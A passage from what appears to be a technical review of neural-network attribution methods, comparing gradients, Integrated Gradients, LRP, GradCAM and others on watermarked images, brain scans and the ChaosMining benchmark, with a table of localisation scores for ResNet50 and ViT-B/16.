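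Taking absolute values before averaging causes a different problem in SmoothGrad. Sarpong and Commey note that the result is then no longer the gradient of any smoothed model. For the earlier function $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, the average derivative is about 1, but the average absolute derivative is about 6.4, so sensitivity that cancels out under noise looks like importance. RIW avoids this within each image because it takes absolute values only after Integrated Gradients has averaged the gradients.

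### Fragile networks, or methods that multiply by the input?

Clark and colleagues tested only networks with the same small convolutional architecture and standard training, without adversarial training or erasure tuning. Their result could therefore apply only to non-robust networks, only to methods that multiply by the input, or to attributions in general.

The random network is the closest to a test of robustness, because it was trained on images in which the watermark appeared independently of the label. For Integrated Gradients, adding the watermark to cat images raised its RIW by 0.69, compared with 1.27 for the clean network, whose AUROC dropped more with watermarks. This difference is in the direction expected under the robustness claim. But 0.69 is about the same as the edge filter's increase of 0.72, so training on random watermarks did not bring the attribution close to zero.

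Three additions to the experiment would help to separate the explanations:

- Plain gradients for the existing networks. If multiplication by the input causes most of the effect, the gradient's RIW should rise much less when the watermark appears.
- The same five methods on a network trained to keep its output constant when the watermark appears. If fragility is the cause, the signed total on the watermark should fall towards zero.
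- An opaque watermark with the same average brightness as the photograph and no sharp edges. If the attributions still mark it, salience is not the explanation.

When the gradient is zero, the score is zero whatever the pixel value, so multiplying by the input can exaggerate a response but not create one. A network could therefore avoid the effect by not responding to an opaque distractor at any point between the baseline and the image. If the distractor is translucent, the network usually has to keep responding to the pixels it covers.

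Earlier work had already raised the suspicion that multiplying by the input makes attributions follow visible edges. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compared maps before and after replacing a network's weights with random ones. Plain gradients and GradCAM changed as they should, while Guided Backprop failed the test. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives an example where the outline of a bird stays visible throughout the randomisation under gradient times input, with similar results for Integrated Gradients. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) traced such failures on images to multiplying by the input. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows more generally that if a method is linear in the model, gives no credit to unused features and has scores that add up to the change in output, then on a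 smooth enough model it equals gradient times input plus a remainder.

A failed randomisation test is not conclusive, though. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), some methods that failed the original test passed a reformulated version whose test images combine several objects.

The results for Deconvolution and LRP-αβ need another explanation, since inverting the colours did not reverse them. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the maps of several methods with modified backward passes, including Deconvolution and LRP, do not depend on the parameters of a network's later layers. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) explains this by how these methods align their maps with the input. If a network stores the link between watermark and class in its later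 layers, such a map would miss it. This would be a fault of the method, and making the network more robust might not fix it.

### Brain scans with a known region

Results from brain scans suggest that not all attributions follow salience. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, used unaltered scans of about 45,000 people. They trained networks to predict measurements of single regions, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, after subtracting the variation that each measurement shares with the rest of the brain. When they removed the region from the scans, predictive accuracy fell to almost nothing.

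SmoothGrad, which does not multiply by the input, consistently placed its attribution on the right region. LRP marked high-contrast structures such as the fluid-filled ventricles, even for networks that predicted something else, and GradCAM often missed the right region. These results did not require robust training. On ImageNet photographs, however, LRP and GradCAM did better than SmoothGrad, perhaps because the objects in photographs tend to be the salient part.

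Gradient times input also did well on the brain scans, so multiplying by the input does not always make an attribution worse. Siegel and colleagues treat every attribution outside the target region as an error of the method. Their check does not fully support this, because removing the region shows that it contains the information but not that the network ignores everything else.

### Small pictures in a field of noise

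The watermark study used a single architecture, but Shi, Kan and colleagues (2024) compared eight architectures in *ChaosMining*, using images in which most pixels are irrelevant to the label by design. They placed a 32 × 32-pixel picture from CIFAR-10 on a 224 × 224-pixel background, either in the centre or at a random position. The background was Gaussian noise or a photograph of flowers, and the label was the class of the small picture.

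They took the 1,024 pixels with the highest attribution, drew the smallest rectangle around them, and divided its overlap with the small picture by the combined area of the two. A rectangle around the whole image scores 0.02. A single stray pixel can lower the score sharply. If 1,023 of the pixels lie on a central picture and one is in a corner, the score drops to about 0.06. Blurring the maps first reduces this risk.

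The table shows the results for a convolutional ResNet50 and for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Ablation is occlusion with a fill value of zero.

| Network and background | Position | Accuracy | Gradient | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, noise | centre | 83% | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| ResNet50, noise | random | 82% | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
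| ResNet50, flowers | centre | 88% | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| ResNet50, flowers | random | 85% | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16, noise | centre | 48% | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| ViT-B/16, noise | random | 25% | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| ViT-B/16, flowers | centre | 53% | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| ViT-B/16, flowers | random | 23% | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

For the ResNet50, the plain gradient found the picture in all four conditions. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, which multiply by the difference from a baseline of zero, did much worse on noise. This is what one would expect if large pixel values attract attribution. The same pattern appeared in audio, where one of ten channels carried a spoken word. With rainforest sounds in the other nine, the gradient put 81% of an LSTM's attribution on the right channel, and Integrated Gradients put 44% there. (An LSTM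 is a type of recurrent network.)

Ablation's high scores for central pictures are probably an artefact of its patch grid. The method divides the image into 49 patches of 32 × 32 pixels, and a picture in the exact centre fills one of them. The advantage disappears when pictures are placed at random positions, where they usually straddle several patches.

Shi and colleagues conclude that attributions are better when the network predicts better. This fits the results for AlexNet and VGG13, which never did better than guessing and scored about 0.02. But accuracy doesn't fully explain the scores. For central pictures, the ViT-B/16 is nearly as accurate on noise as on flowers, yet its gradient scores 0.09 on noise and 0.67 on flowers.

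The ResNet50's gradient gave good results here, whereas standard networks had large gradients in BlockMNIST's null block. One likely reason is that the null block never changes, so training doesn't penalise a network for being sensitive to changes there. In *ChaosMining* the background differs in every image, and a network that responds to it makes worse predictions. Random backgrounds may therefore have made these networks somewhat robust to the distractor without any special training method. *ChaosMining* does not measure how much the output changes when only the background does, so this explanation is untested.
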